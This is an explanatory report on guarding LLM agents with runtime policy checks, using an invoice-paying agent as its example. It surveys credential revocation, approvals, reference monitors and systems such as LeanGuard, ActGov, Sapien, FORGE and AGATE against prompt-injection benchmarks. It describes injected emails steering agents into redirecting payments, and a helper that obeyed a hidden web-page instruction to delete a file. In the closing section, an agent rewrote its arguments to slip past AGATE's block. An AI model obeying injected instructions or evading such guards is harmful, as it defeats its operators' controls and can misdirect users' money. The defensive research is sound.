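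| 5-minute credential | 50 calls | 50 calls | 22 calls |

If revocation is fast, the credential's lifetime hardly matters, which supports Microsoft's decision to lengthen it. But *x* is measured from the theft, so it includes the time the company takes to notice. If nobody notices the theft, only the left-hand column applies, and the short-lived credential reduces the exposure by a factor of 12.

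The figures are for a thief who works at the agent's pace and can steal only one credential. A faster thief could make more calls, and one who stayed on the agent's machine could copy each new credential as it arrived.

None of this helps when the attacker steers the agent instead of stealing its credentials. Suppose the invoice agent reads an email with injected instructions four minutes into its run. It asks for new credentials at the fifth and tenth minutes and gets them, because its build hasn't changed and it still holds its private key. It can follow the attacker's instructions until the run ends, eight minutes and 160 calls later. Cutting the credentials' lifetime to 30 seconds would only make the agent renew them more often.

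Revocation still works against an agent that an attacker is steering, as long as something detects the steering. The company can then end that instance's access or refuse its next renewal. If detection and revocation together take two minutes, the agent makes 40 calls under the attacker's influence instead of 160. A short lifetime helps only if the revocation signal fails to arrive and the company refuses the renewal.

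### Fresh evidence before each change

A company can also require new evidence before each action that changes something, even if no one has raised an alarm. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, using systems in which an orchestrator agent passes work to four helpers. In each task, they gave one helper a risky goal, such as following an instruction hidden in a web page. The other three worked for the user and could contradict that helper.

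The risk spread less often when the orchestrator corrected itself early. Among tasks where all four helpers had reported and at least one contradicted another's response, the risk spread in 13.4 percent of those where the correction came before the first action and 56.5 percent of those where it came later. The two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways, so timing may not explain the whole gap. But a correction made after the first action often comes too late to prevent much.

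The rule itself is a small program outside the model that keeps one marker, "verified", for each helper's session:

1. The marker starts as false.
2. If the helper requests an action that changes something while the marker is false, the program rejects the request and asks for a current check that only reads.
3. When the helper completes an approved check, the marker becomes true, and the next change can go ahead.
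4. When that change is complete, the marker returns to false, so a further change needs a further check.

The invoice agent could read ten purchase orders without any extra step, but paying two invoices would require two checks, one for each payment. A single check at the start of the run would not be enough to justify a payment in the eleventh minute.

Mao and colleagues tried the rule with a single model, Minimax-M3, in three programs that run agents. The results were disappointing:

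| Program | Average time per task | Harm score at the end of the task (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Rose from 153 to 341 seconds | Fell from 17.6 to 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | Rose from 285 to 370 seconds | Rose from 16.7 to 17.7 |
| Pi | Rose from 132 to 187 seconds | Rose from 20.6 to 21.6 |

Some other measures improved. For example, the score for overlooking risks under OpenCode fell from 24.9 to 13.4. But the agents often did about as much damage as before and just took longer to do it.

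The likely reason is that the rule requires a check but doesn't require its result to support the action. A helper can read a relevant file, learn that the action is dangerous, and then request it again with the marker set to true. The source of the evidence matters too. In one run without the rule, a helper sent to verify another's work read the same web page, followed the same hidden instruction and tried to delete the same file.

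A stronger version would take both the choice of evidence and the comparison away from the model. Before the invoice agent pays, the enforcement point could fetch the supplier's record from a system that suppliers can't write to, compare the account numbers, and refuse the payment if they differ. The evidence would be fresh, independent of the email and decisive. Someone has to define in advance which evidence each action needs, so this version suits routine payments better than unforeseen tasks.

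### Approvals that no longer fit

A person's approval is also a check made before the action, and it can fail if it omits a detail that changes before the agent acts. Suppose the manager approves a payment of 4,200 euros to a supplier at 10:02. At 10:05 the invoice agent, following an injected instruction, changes the supplier's bank account, and at 10:06 it pays. If the approval names only the supplier and the amount, it still appears to cover the payment, although the money goes to an account the manager never saw.

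The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact action. The system that asks the manager can compute a hash of the supplier, account number, amount and invoice number, and sign it together with her answer and an expiry time. The payment service recomputes the hash from the payment it is about to make and refuses the payment if any of these details has changed. It also records the approval as used, so the agent can't present it twice. Transaction tokens protect the details of a request in a similar way, but only once they are issued.

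An approval can also match the payment exactly and still be out of date. If a colleague paid the same invoice by hand at 10:04, every detail the manager approved is unchanged, but the company no longer owes the money. An expiry time reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The payment service has to check the current status of the invoice and of the manager's authority when it executes the payment.

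The manager must also see the true details. Kasselman and colleagues describe having the authorization server contact the user directly, for example through an app on her phone, rather than through a window that the agent controls. They caution that the protocol they suggest for this doesn't work well when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task.

People also answer slowly. If the manager takes 20 minutes to reply, the agent that asked has been gone for at least eight. The payment service can store the proposed payment and check everything again when the answer arrives, so that the approval doesn't depend on the agent still running. This is better than keeping the agent running, which would give it more time to read hostile emails.

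### Slow and unavailable checks

If an agent has to wait half a second for a check before every call, 240 calls add two minutes to a 12-minute run. If only a tenth of the calls change anything and the company limits fresh checks to those, the 24 checks add 12 seconds. The other calls can rely on a recent check, although a read-only call can still expose confidential data to a hijacked agent.

Frequent checks also make the agent depend more on the service that answers them. If each query independently has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, a run with 240 queries has a 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 21 percent, chance of at least one failure, compared with about 2 percent for a run with 24. In practice, failures tend to cluster in outages, so fewer runs would fail than if failures were independent, but many agents would fail together.

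The company must therefore decide beforehand what happens when the checking service does not respond. A system fails open if it allows the action and fails closed if it blocks it. Failing open keeps work going, but it gives an attacker a reason to disable the service. If the system fails closed, an outage stops every agent that depends on the service.

Microsoft's location rules involve a related choice, about what to do when two answers conflict rather than when one is missing. A user sometimes reaches Entra from a permitted address but the mail server from a forbidden one, often because of how the company routes its traffic. In standard mode, Entra allows this by issuing a one-hour token that suspends the address check at the mail server. Strict mode removes this exception, and Microsoft suggests it for companies with stable networks. The invoice agent could complete five runs within the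 one-hour exception.

The right choice depends on the action. The invoice agent could keep reading purchase orders for a minute under the last valid decision, since a short delay in withdrawing that access would rarely do much harm. Payments should fail closed, because the company may never recover 5,000 euros sent to the wrong account. Most invoices are due in days or weeks, so waiting an hour for the decision point to come back online costs the company almost nothing.

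## Rules on single actions

A company that blocks payments during an outage also needs rules for which payments to allow at other times. The simplest rules apply to one action at a time, and an enforcement point checks each proposed call against them.

The usual standard for such an enforcement point is more than 50 years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a running program to use data, devices or other programs against the rights of the user the program runs for. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson assumed that some of them would write programs to attack it. He therefore set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

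- Nobody can tamper with it. If the invoice agent has a tool that edits files, the company must keep the rules somewhere that tool can't reach.
- It checks every relevant action. A check in front of the payment tool is not enough if the agent can also open the bank's website in a browser and pay there.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test. A few dozen rules in ordinary code can meet this requirement. A language model that judges each payment can't, because nobody can work out in advance how it will respond to every possible email.

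### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can't enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limit for monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the run so far but no information about what the program will do later. Schneider showed that it can enforce a rule only if three things are true:

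1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs that might have happened.
2. Once a partial run has broken the rule, no later step can repair the violation. If a repair were possible, the monitor would have to let the violation pass and hope, and the program might stop before making the repair.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property. Informally, it requires that some particular bad thing never happens.

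The rule "Never pay anyone who is not in the company's supplier register" is a safety property, because a payment that breaks it does so at a definite step and nothing the agent does afterwards changes that. The monitor needs only the proposed payment and the register to block the payment before it goes through.

A monitor can't enforce the rule "every invoice is eventually settled" by halting the agent. If an invoice is unpaid in the fifth minute, the agent may still pay it in the sixth, so there is no step at which the agent has broken the rule, and halting it would only prevent it from paying. The rule is a liveness property, meaning that any partial run could still continue in a way that satisfies it. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide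 it.

Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor still can't ensure that the invoice is paid. If no invoice may stay open for more than 100 calls, the monitor can enforce the rule by ending the run after 99 calls, with the invoice still unpaid. If the deadline is 30 days, halting the agent doesn't help, because time keeps passing. Schneider makes both points about a limit on how long a user may have to wait for a resource.

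Enforcement points for agents usually refuse a call and let the run continue, which is gentler than halting. According to Schneider, giving a monitor the option of notifying the program of a violation doesn't enlarge the set of rules it can enforce. A monitor that changes the program's actions is more powerful. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, compared four types:

| Monitor | What it can do |
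|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the program |
| Suppression automaton | Halt the program or skip single actions |
| Insertion automaton | Halt the program or add actions of its own |
| Edit automaton | All of these |

They also set two standards for good enforcement. Soundness means every action the monitor lets through obeys the rule. Transparency means the monitor doesn't change the meaning of a run that already obeyed the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocks everything never lets a bad payment through.

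Suppose the company requires a ledger entry before or after every payment. A payment without an entry isn't a permanent violation, because the entry may still follow, so a halting monitor can't enforce exactly this rule. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the agent proposes the entry, and then release both. This doesn't suit an agent because, when a program has to wait for each result, the monitor often needs to pass valid actions on without delay, as Ligatti and colleagues observe. The automaton could instead let the payment through, write the entry itself, and suppress any duplicate the agent proposes later.

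An edit automaton still can't guarantee that every invoice gets paid. To insert a missing payment, it would have to find out whether the goods arrived and how much the company owes, which is the agent's job. It could make a weaker guarantee, such as that every invoice still open at the end of a run goes on the clerk's list.

### Checking what the user intended

The rule "Act as the user intended" fails for another reason. Suppose the manager asks one copy of the agent to pay invoice 903 and another copy only to check it. Both propose a payment of 1,840 euros to supplier 4711. The two calls are identical, so no rule based only on the call can allow the first and block the second.

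The enforcement point could require the agent to give a reason, but a hijacked agent can give a plausible one. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose a way to use the reason without trusting it. The agent has to state it as a set of specific claims, including the purpose of the call, its expected effect, the risk, and any untrusted material that the call depends on. A server compares these claims with facts it holds independently, such as a record of what the user asked for. For amounts, it checks that

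proposed amount ≤ claimed amount ≤ amount in the user's request

If the manager's request covers up to 2,000 euros, the agent can claim 1,900 and pay 1,840. A claim of 5,000 would contradict the request, so the server would deny the call. Uncertain or incomplete claims go to a person for review. Even a false claim can't give the agent a right that it didn't already have.

The server produced the specified outcome in all 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote for it, including 96 with serious contradictions. This shows that the program follows its specification, but is little evidence of how many real attacks it would catch. In a separate check with 12 attacks based on a public benchmark, the existing controls already prevented immediate approval of all of them, and the new layer denied them outright.

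The scheme also shifts the difficulty to interpreting the record of what the user asked for. If the manager writes "sort out the Meyer invoices", a person or a system has to decide whether that includes paying them.

### One rule, step by step

The payee rule is much easier to write down. The version below adds a spending limit and a few other conditions:

```
Subject:      an invoice agent acting for a user who may approve payments
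Action:       pay
Arguments:    supplier, account, amount, invoice
Permit if:    the amount is above 0 and at most 5,000 euros
Require:      the supplier is in the register
              the account is the one registered for that supplier
              the invoice is open
Forbid if:    the supplier is on the fraud list
Default:      deny
```

Its structure follows LeanGuard, a guard for agents that Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) present in *LEANGUARD*. A call goes through if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no part of the evaluation fails. Suppose the agent proposes to pay supplier 4711 the 1,840 euros for invoice 903, to an account ending in 82. The enforcement point then works through the rule:

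1. It reads the subject from the agent's token rather than from the model's output. The token names the manager, who may approve payments.
2. It confirms that the call contains all four arguments in the right form.
3. It compares the amount with the limit. The permit applies, because 1,840 is below 5,000.
4. It fetches the supplier's record from the register and the invoice's status from the ledger. The account matches, and the invoice is open.
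5. It looks for the supplier on the fraud list and finds no entry.
6. Every lookup worked, so it allows the payment.

If an injected email leads the model to propose an account ending in 17, the call still fails at step 4. If the agent tries to open a new credit line, the enforcement point denies it by default because no permit covers that action.

LeanGuard denies a call when it can't evaluate a condition, rather than treating the condition as false. This matters if the fraud list fails to load, because a program that treated the missing list as empty would clear the supplier. LeanGuard also records each payment before sending it, so if the bank's reply gets lost, the agent can't pay the same invoice again while the outcome is unknown.

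Not every system denies by default. FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, lets rules both allow and deny actions. A denial always overrides a permission, and the company chooses what happens when no rule applies. If it allows such actions, the agent can open credit lines until someone writes a rule against it.

The payee rule is only as reliable as the register. If the agent is allowed to change a supplier's account in one call and pay the supplier in the next, both calls can pass the check. Palumbo and colleagues give a similar example in which emailing text is harmless if it comes from a public document but not if it comes from a confidential file. Such cases need rules that cover several actions together.

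### LeanGuard's results

Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. They proved that LeanGuard's decision always matches the formal definition of its rules, which comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that people can verify the monitor. The proof doesn't show that the rules express what the company wants. The guarantee also assumes that every consequential call passes through LeanGuard and that the facts it receives are true.

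The researchers tested it on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools, and another model plays the customer. A model helped turn the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce into 45 rules, which people then corrected. Five Qwen models, with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 tasks each under three conditions:

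| | No guard | Guard that only refuses | Guard that explains refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Tasks with a violation, according to a judge model | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the same rules defined the forbidden calls and stopped them. The bottom row is a more independent test, since the judge compared the agent's actions with the original written policy. But the judge was one of the five models in the experiment, and an audit found that it sometimes ignored evidence that justified a call.

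LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, compared with the 33 that did damage without it. The larger number overstates the benefit because it comes from two guarded conditions and includes repeated attempts, calls to tools the agent didn't have, and 72 faults in the software that connects LeanGuard to the benchmark. Another 164 calls broke no rules except two that were stricter than the benchmark's policy.

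Explaining a refusal helped a little. Agents then met the missing requirement and completed 9.1 percent of the refused actions, compared with 5.5 percent after refusals without an explanation. The researchers also tried a repair inspired by edit automata, in which Lean searches for a similar call that the rules allow. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, in a median of two milliseconds. They tested this in a replay after the experiment, so no agent received a repaired call.

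The results look much more impressive on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, but the agents also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. The success rate of direct injections, where the malicious instruction is in the user's own request, fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. For indirect injections, such as a supplier's malicious email, it fell from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. Success at ordinary tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent because the researchers had let the agents read data but not change it, which would prevent an invoice agent from making any payments.

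In DTap's telecoms tasks, which rarely required changes, the success rate for ordinary tasks stayed at about 75 percent, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. So read-only permissions are very effective for read-only work. The experiments did not test an attack on an agent whose rules allow some payments, which is the case that matters most for the invoice agent. The DTap rules allowed no changes, and the τ²-bench tasks tested policy compliance rather than injection.

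A check on tool calls also can't prevent harm done through the agent's reply. In customer service and travel, attacks of this kind succeeded in 30.2 percent of runs with the guard and 41.0 percent without it. The invoice agent could tell the clerk that it has verified a supplier's new bank details, and she might then enter them herself.

### When blocking an action helps the task

LeanGuard slightly reduced the number of tasks completed, but a smaller set of rules increased it in the airline part of the same benchmark. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four short checks, called gates, one of which blocks cancellations that the airline's policy doesn't allow. With GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, the gates raised the share of successful attempts from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, over 50 tasks with five attempts each. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave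 almost the same gain.

The gates helped because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. In 78 percent of the failures without gates, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. When a gate blocks a forbidden request, the agent sees the refusal and can try something else. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked at least one call, the success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

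In the benchmark's shop, the tools already reject many forbidden requests themselves. Gates there moved success from 62.5 to 57.8 percent in a small test, a difference that could also be chance. The gain therefore depends on several conditions:

- The tool would otherwise carry out the forbidden action.
- A program can evaluate the rule from the call and the current records.
- The tasks tempt the agent to break the rule.
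- The agent can find another way after a refusal. In one airline task, it kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts.

Better models may benefit less from the gates. GPT-5.2's score rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent with the same four gates, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

The gates also made mistakes. The researchers compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution and counted a false denial if the solution contained that call:

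| Gate | Calls blocked | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 0 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage charges must be correct | 42 | 40 |
| Number of passengers can't change | 9 | 0 |

About a fifth of the denials were therefore wrong, mostly because of the baggage gate. Nearly all the gain in completed tasks came from the cancellation gate. A program applies a badly written rule just as consistently as a good one, so the company has to audit each rule separately.

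Even a low rate of false denials creates work. If the invoice agent makes 24 payments per run and a rule wrongly blocks 1 percent of them, a clerk has to sort out about ten payments after 40 runs in a working day. A benchmark score is a poor measure of the harm from errors, because it counts a legitimate payment that arrives a day late the same as the theft of 5,000 euros. Reddy and colleagues also tested their gates on tasks they had available while writing the gates, whereas a company's rules have to handle invoices nobody has seen yet.

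### Progent, AgentSpec and ActGov

Three other systems also check each tool call against explicit rules but express those rules differently. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes Progent, whose rules restrict which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. For the invoice agent, a rule could allow the payment tool only for amounts up to 5,000 euros and accounts on a given list. Progent can also change the rules during a task. It uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions, to determine whether a change narrows or widens what the agent may do.

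According to Sankar and colleagues, an AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition, and a response. For example, when an agent proposes a payment, a rule could check whether the account matches the register and stop the call if it doesn't. Because each rule specifies its own response, different violations can have different consequences.

ActGov, the system that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, first converts each call and its circumstances into a fixed set of records with a limited number of possible values. Ordinary code fills in some of them, such as whether the task's permissions include the tool. A language model fills in others, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted email. Three layers of rules then apply to the records:

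- Task permissions restrict the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request needs.
- Hard invariants apply to every task. One could forbid any payment to an account taken from an email.
- Procedural obligations require a further step in doubtful cases, such as the user's approval.

Code makes the final decision, so the same records always lead to the same result. But if the model wrongly records that an account number came from the user, the code will consistently reach the wrong decision.

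Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with Progent on two benchmarks that place malicious instructions in the material agents read. AgentDojo has tasks in areas such as banking and travel. AgentDyn has longer ones, in which the agent often has to take legitimate instructions from third parties. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model, the results were:

| | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
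|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |

The two systems differ little in security. AgentDyn's test half contained 280 attacks, so the last column amounts to about four successful attacks against Progent and two against ActGov. But agents could still do much more of their work on AgentDyn under ActGov, which also did better there with the three other models tested.

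However, ActGov had an advantage in this comparison because its developers built its rules from the other half of each benchmark, while the competing systems had no such preparation. The developers also split the benchmarks by pairs of task and attack, not by task, so the same task could appear in both halves. AgentDyn has only 60 user tasks, and the published percentages suggest that the test covered all of them, so ActGov's rules had probably been fitted to the tasks it was tested on.

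### Who writes the rules for a new task

A company can write the payee rule once and use it for years. Permissions for a particular task are harder to write, because the manager may ask for something different each time.

If an operator writes fixed permissions for every task, they are available immediately and people can review them without time pressure. But they have to cover requests that nobody foresaw, so the operator again has to choose between making them too narrow and too broad. LeanGuard's results with read-only permissions illustrate how much work overly narrow permissions can prevent. People also make mistakes when turning a written policy into code, as happened with the baggage gate.

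A model can instead write permissions for each task. If the manager asks the agent to pay three invoices from supplier 4711, the model could permit only those three payments and the lookups they require. This is much narrower than a standing permission, but the model may leave out a tool that the task needs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Progent's uneven results partly reflect how well different models assign privileges. If the model reads suppliers' emails before it writes the permissions, an attacker can use those emails to influence the permissions. ActGov prevents this by deriving task permissions only from the user's original request.

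The remaining option is to have a model draft the rules and people review them. In ActGov's main experiment, GPT-5.5 drafted and revised the rules over ten rounds. After each revision, a solver searched for a combination of records in which the rules would allow something that a stated security requirement forbids. If it found one, the model had to revise the rules again. Administrators then reviewed the result. The solver checks the rules only against stated requirements, so it cannot detect that a requirement is missing.

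Zhang and colleagues also tried drafting the rules fully automatically, with fewer rounds, less training material and no human review. On AgentDyn, the agent had completed 60.0 percent of its tasks in the main experiment. It completed 53.3 percent with automatically drafted rules from DeepSeek-v4-pro and about 30 percent with those from two other models. Attacks succeeded no more often than in the main experiment, so the unreviewed rules failed by blocking too much. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of skipping review from the effects of the other changes.

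Even reviewed rules did badly on unfamiliar work. When the researchers applied the rules from AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0 percent of its tasks. A person could review new rules for each new task, but that brings back the problems of slow answers and unread requests.

The company can avoid many of these reviews by combining fixed and generated rules. An operator writes the rules that must always hold, such as the payee rule and the limit of 5,000 euros. A model then writes permissions for each task, and these permissions can only restrict the agent further. A solver like Progent's could accept a narrower permission automatically and send any wider one to a person. A poorly written permission might leave an invoice unpaid, but it couldn't authorise a payment that the operator's rules forbid.

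## Rules on sequences of actions and data flows

A rule that checks one call at a time can't enforce a limit on a total. Suppose the company limits its invoice agents to 5,000 euros per payment and 10,000 euros a day between them, and an attacker gets them to make three payments of 4,900 euros in one day. Each payment is within the per-payment limit, but together they come to 14,700 euros. To stop the third, the enforcement point needs state, a record of earlier events that it consults before each decision.

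### Totals across several runs

If one instance makes all three payments, its history shows the breach. If three instances make one payment each, each history contains only one harmless payment, and all three instances are gone within 12 minutes. The company therefore has to keep a running total outside the agents, for example in the payment service. It should keep this total per bank account, because a total per instance would restart from zero with every run, and a total per user would give each manager's agents a separate 10,000-euro limit.

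The counter has to cope with payments that arrive at the same moment. Suppose the agents have paid 4,900 euros so far, and two instances each ask to pay another 4,900. If the service checks both requests before recording either, each check gives a total of 9,800 euros, and both payments go out. The service can prevent this by reserving the amount in the same uninterrupted step as the check:

paid today + reserved + proposed amount ≤ 10,000 euros

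The first request then reserves 4,900 euros, and the second fails because the total would be 14,700. If the bank rejects a payment, the service releases the reservation. If the bank's reply gets lost, the reservation should stay until someone finds out whether the payment went through.

A limit per calendar day resets at midnight, so the agents could pay 9,800 euros at 23:59 and the same again at 00:01. A rolling window prevents this by adding up the payments of the past 24 hours. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tried a similar rule, which flags the third operation of a device within six hours. It worked, but they could test it only on logs they had written themselves, because none of the three collections of agent runs they studied records the time of each call.

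*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate between an agent and its tools that keeps a ledger outside the model. An operator can authorise a tool in advance, with limits on the amount per call, the total amount and the number of uses. When the gate allows a call, it records the call in the ledger before the tool runs. If the gate can't read the amount in a call, an authorisation with an amount limit doesn't cover that call.

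By default, a user's approval in AGATE lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses of exactly the same call. A second ledger detects repeated effects and triggers a request for a new approval, so a manager who approves one payment of 1,840 euros doesn't authorise three. Each approval belongs to one session, so approvals alone can't enforce a limit across three instances.

### A Sapien policy, call by call

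Other rules concern the order of calls and the values that pass from one to the next. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that creates such rules for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. Like ActGov, Sapien keeps emails and web pages away from this model.

For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices before it pays. It also allows payment only to Acme and checks the amount against the list. If the policy only gave the agent permission to use the payment tool, the agent could pay any amount to anyone.

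A longer example shows how Sapien keeps track of what has happened. The user wants the agent to forward Acme's invoice to the accounting department and to answer a question from Bob. In words, the policy is:

```
Part A: search the emails, then forward an Acme invoice that this search found
Part B: search the emails, then reply to a message from Bob that this search found
The steps of A and B may alternate in any order.
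```

When the agent searches for the first time, Sapien can't yet tell which part the search belongs to, so it keeps both possibilities open:

| Call | What Sapien has on record afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Search for "Bob" | Either the search for part A or the search for part B |
| 2. Search for "Acme" | Either call 1 was for A and call 2 for B, or the reverse |
| 3. Forward email 9 | Only the second possibility, because email 9 is an Acme invoice that call 2 found |
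| 4. Reply to email 7 | The same possibility, with both parts complete |

Sapien allows a call if at least one remaining possibility permits it. It would have blocked the agent from forwarding a message that neither search returned. It would also block a second forwarding after call 4, because both parts are finished by then.

A condition can also add up the amounts of earlier payments, so a Sapien policy could limit the total within a task. It couldn't enforce the daily limit of 10,000 euros, because each policy covers a single task.

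To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is stricter than the usual test, which also credits the defence when the model happens to ignore the malicious text. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools drawn up for each task:

| Test set | Attacks ruled out by a tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
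|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks on short office and banking tasks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks on longer tasks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The tool list does well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. For Toolathlon, the researchers wrote attacks that misuse the task's own tools, which is closer to the situation of an invoice agent that must be able to pay. On both test sets, over 80 percent of the attacks that Sapien missed depended on the meaning of text. For example, one aimed to turn a rejection of a job candidate into a recommendation to hire, which no rule on tools and amounts can detect.

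With Sapien, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The main drawback is the added time. On Toolathlon, writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per task, which would be a fifth of the invoice agent's run. An agent that does the same job every time could reuse a policy, and Tiffany and colleagues suggest storing templates for similar tasks.

### Labels on data

A sequence can also do harm by moving data to the wrong place. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, instructions tell the agent to copy a server's secret key, described as a "deployment check" value, from a file into a public internet address record. Reading a file and updating a record are both routine, but together they expose the key.

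Information-flow control addresses this with labels, in three stages:

1. Someone labels the sources. The supplier register might be trusted and confidential, and an email from outside untrusted and public.
2. Labels propagate. Anything the system derives from several sources gets the strictest label among them.
3. The enforcement point checks the label at the point of release, where data leaves the company or an action takes effect.

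For labels with a simple order, such as public below sensitive, the second stage is a maximum:

label of result = max(label of source 1, label of source 2, …)

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, illustrate the method with three commands. An agent may upload a public status report to the website GitHub, but it must not upload the company's list of servers, which is sensitive:

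| Command | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Public | Allowed |
| 2. Copy the server list over the report | Sensitive | Allowed |
| 3. Upload the report | Sensitive | Denied |

The first and third commands are identical, and only the label distinguishes them. Copying the list through several temporary files first would make no difference, because every copy keeps the label.

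### How labels spread through a model's context

Propagation is precise for a copied file because the system can determine where the content came from. But a language model reads its whole context before it produces an output, and nobody can reliably say which parts influenced the result. FORGE, the rule system by Palumbo and colleagues, therefore takes the cautious approach of recording every model output as dependent on every message in the history that the model received.

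Under that assumption, every output soon carries a label. The invoice agent reads a supplier's email in its first minute, and from then on all its outputs count as untrusted, even a correct payment to a registered account. If the company forbids payments that depend on untrusted data, the agent can't pay any invoice that arrives by email.

One remedy is to keep the material out of the model's context. FIDES, an earlier information-flow control system, can do this by hiding selected tool results. Another remedy is to judge each argument of a call separately, as in the rule that an email may supply an amount but not a bank account.

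Palumbo and colleagues compared rules of both types on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, an older model. One policy, taken from FIDES, labelled the agent's information flow and blocked consequential calls from an untrusted context. The other checked whether the user had asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. In all three conditions, the program repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which itself makes attacks harder:

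| | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Labels on the information flow | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Rules on actions and their arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The two sets of rules were about equally secure, given the variation between repeated runs. The rules on arguments let the agent do nearly twice as much work, though they still caused it to fail about a fifth of the tasks. Whoever writes such rules has to decide in advance which sources may supply each argument. That is manageable for a payment tool with four arguments but much harder for an agent with hundreds of tools.

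### Influence that passes between agents

Labels also have to follow messages between agents. Suppose the invoice agent reads a malicious email and asks a helper to make the payment. The helper never received the email, so its own history shows no untrusted input.

FORGE handles this with a graph of events that covers all the agents. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. A rule can then follow the arrows backwards for any number of steps:

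- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input.
- An event is also tainted if it depends on a tainted event.
- A payment by a helper is forbidden if it is tainted and the account isn't in the register.

The last line is adapted to the invoice agent. Arrows lead from the email to the agent's request and from the request to the helper's payment, so the payment counts as tainted.

A graph is better than a single log because agents work at the same time. If two agents act within the same second, you can't tell from their order in a log whether either influenced the other. The graph has an arrow only where one agent could have received something from another. Before FORGE decides on a call, it waits until the graph contains everything that led up to that call. Even so, the median decision took less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once. The method fails if the software doesn't record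 a channel between agents, such as a shared file, because the arrow is then missing.

Palumbo and colleagues tested rules that span several agents on MALADE, a system in which five agents look for links between drugs and health problems. An agent needed a supervisor's approval to read official drug labels, and approval for one session didn't carry over to the next. Without FORGE, the agents read the labels 40 times without approval in 15 runs. With it, they never did, and all 15 answers were still correct. The average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because agents asked for approval only after being refused.

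The requirement for fresh approval suits short-lived agents, because a new instance can't inherit permission from one that has ended. The test shows that FORGE can enforce a required step across several agents. But nobody attacked the agents, so the test doesn't show how well FORGE would trace data if someone deliberately tried to hide its source.

### Tracing where a value came from

Rules on arguments need a way to establish where a value came from. AGATE does this by matching text. It stores 12-character fragments of the files, web pages and tool results that the agent has read, and looks for them in the fields that a later call would send. This avoids spreading a label over the whole context, but the match fails if the agent changes the text.

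That happened in one test, where a file contained a forged claim that the user had permanently approved the deletion of emails. AGATE blocked the agent's first attempt. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and its second attempt went through, though the mailbox was simulated. The comparison also interferes with legitimate work, which often consists of copying text. AGATE refused at least one call in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios.

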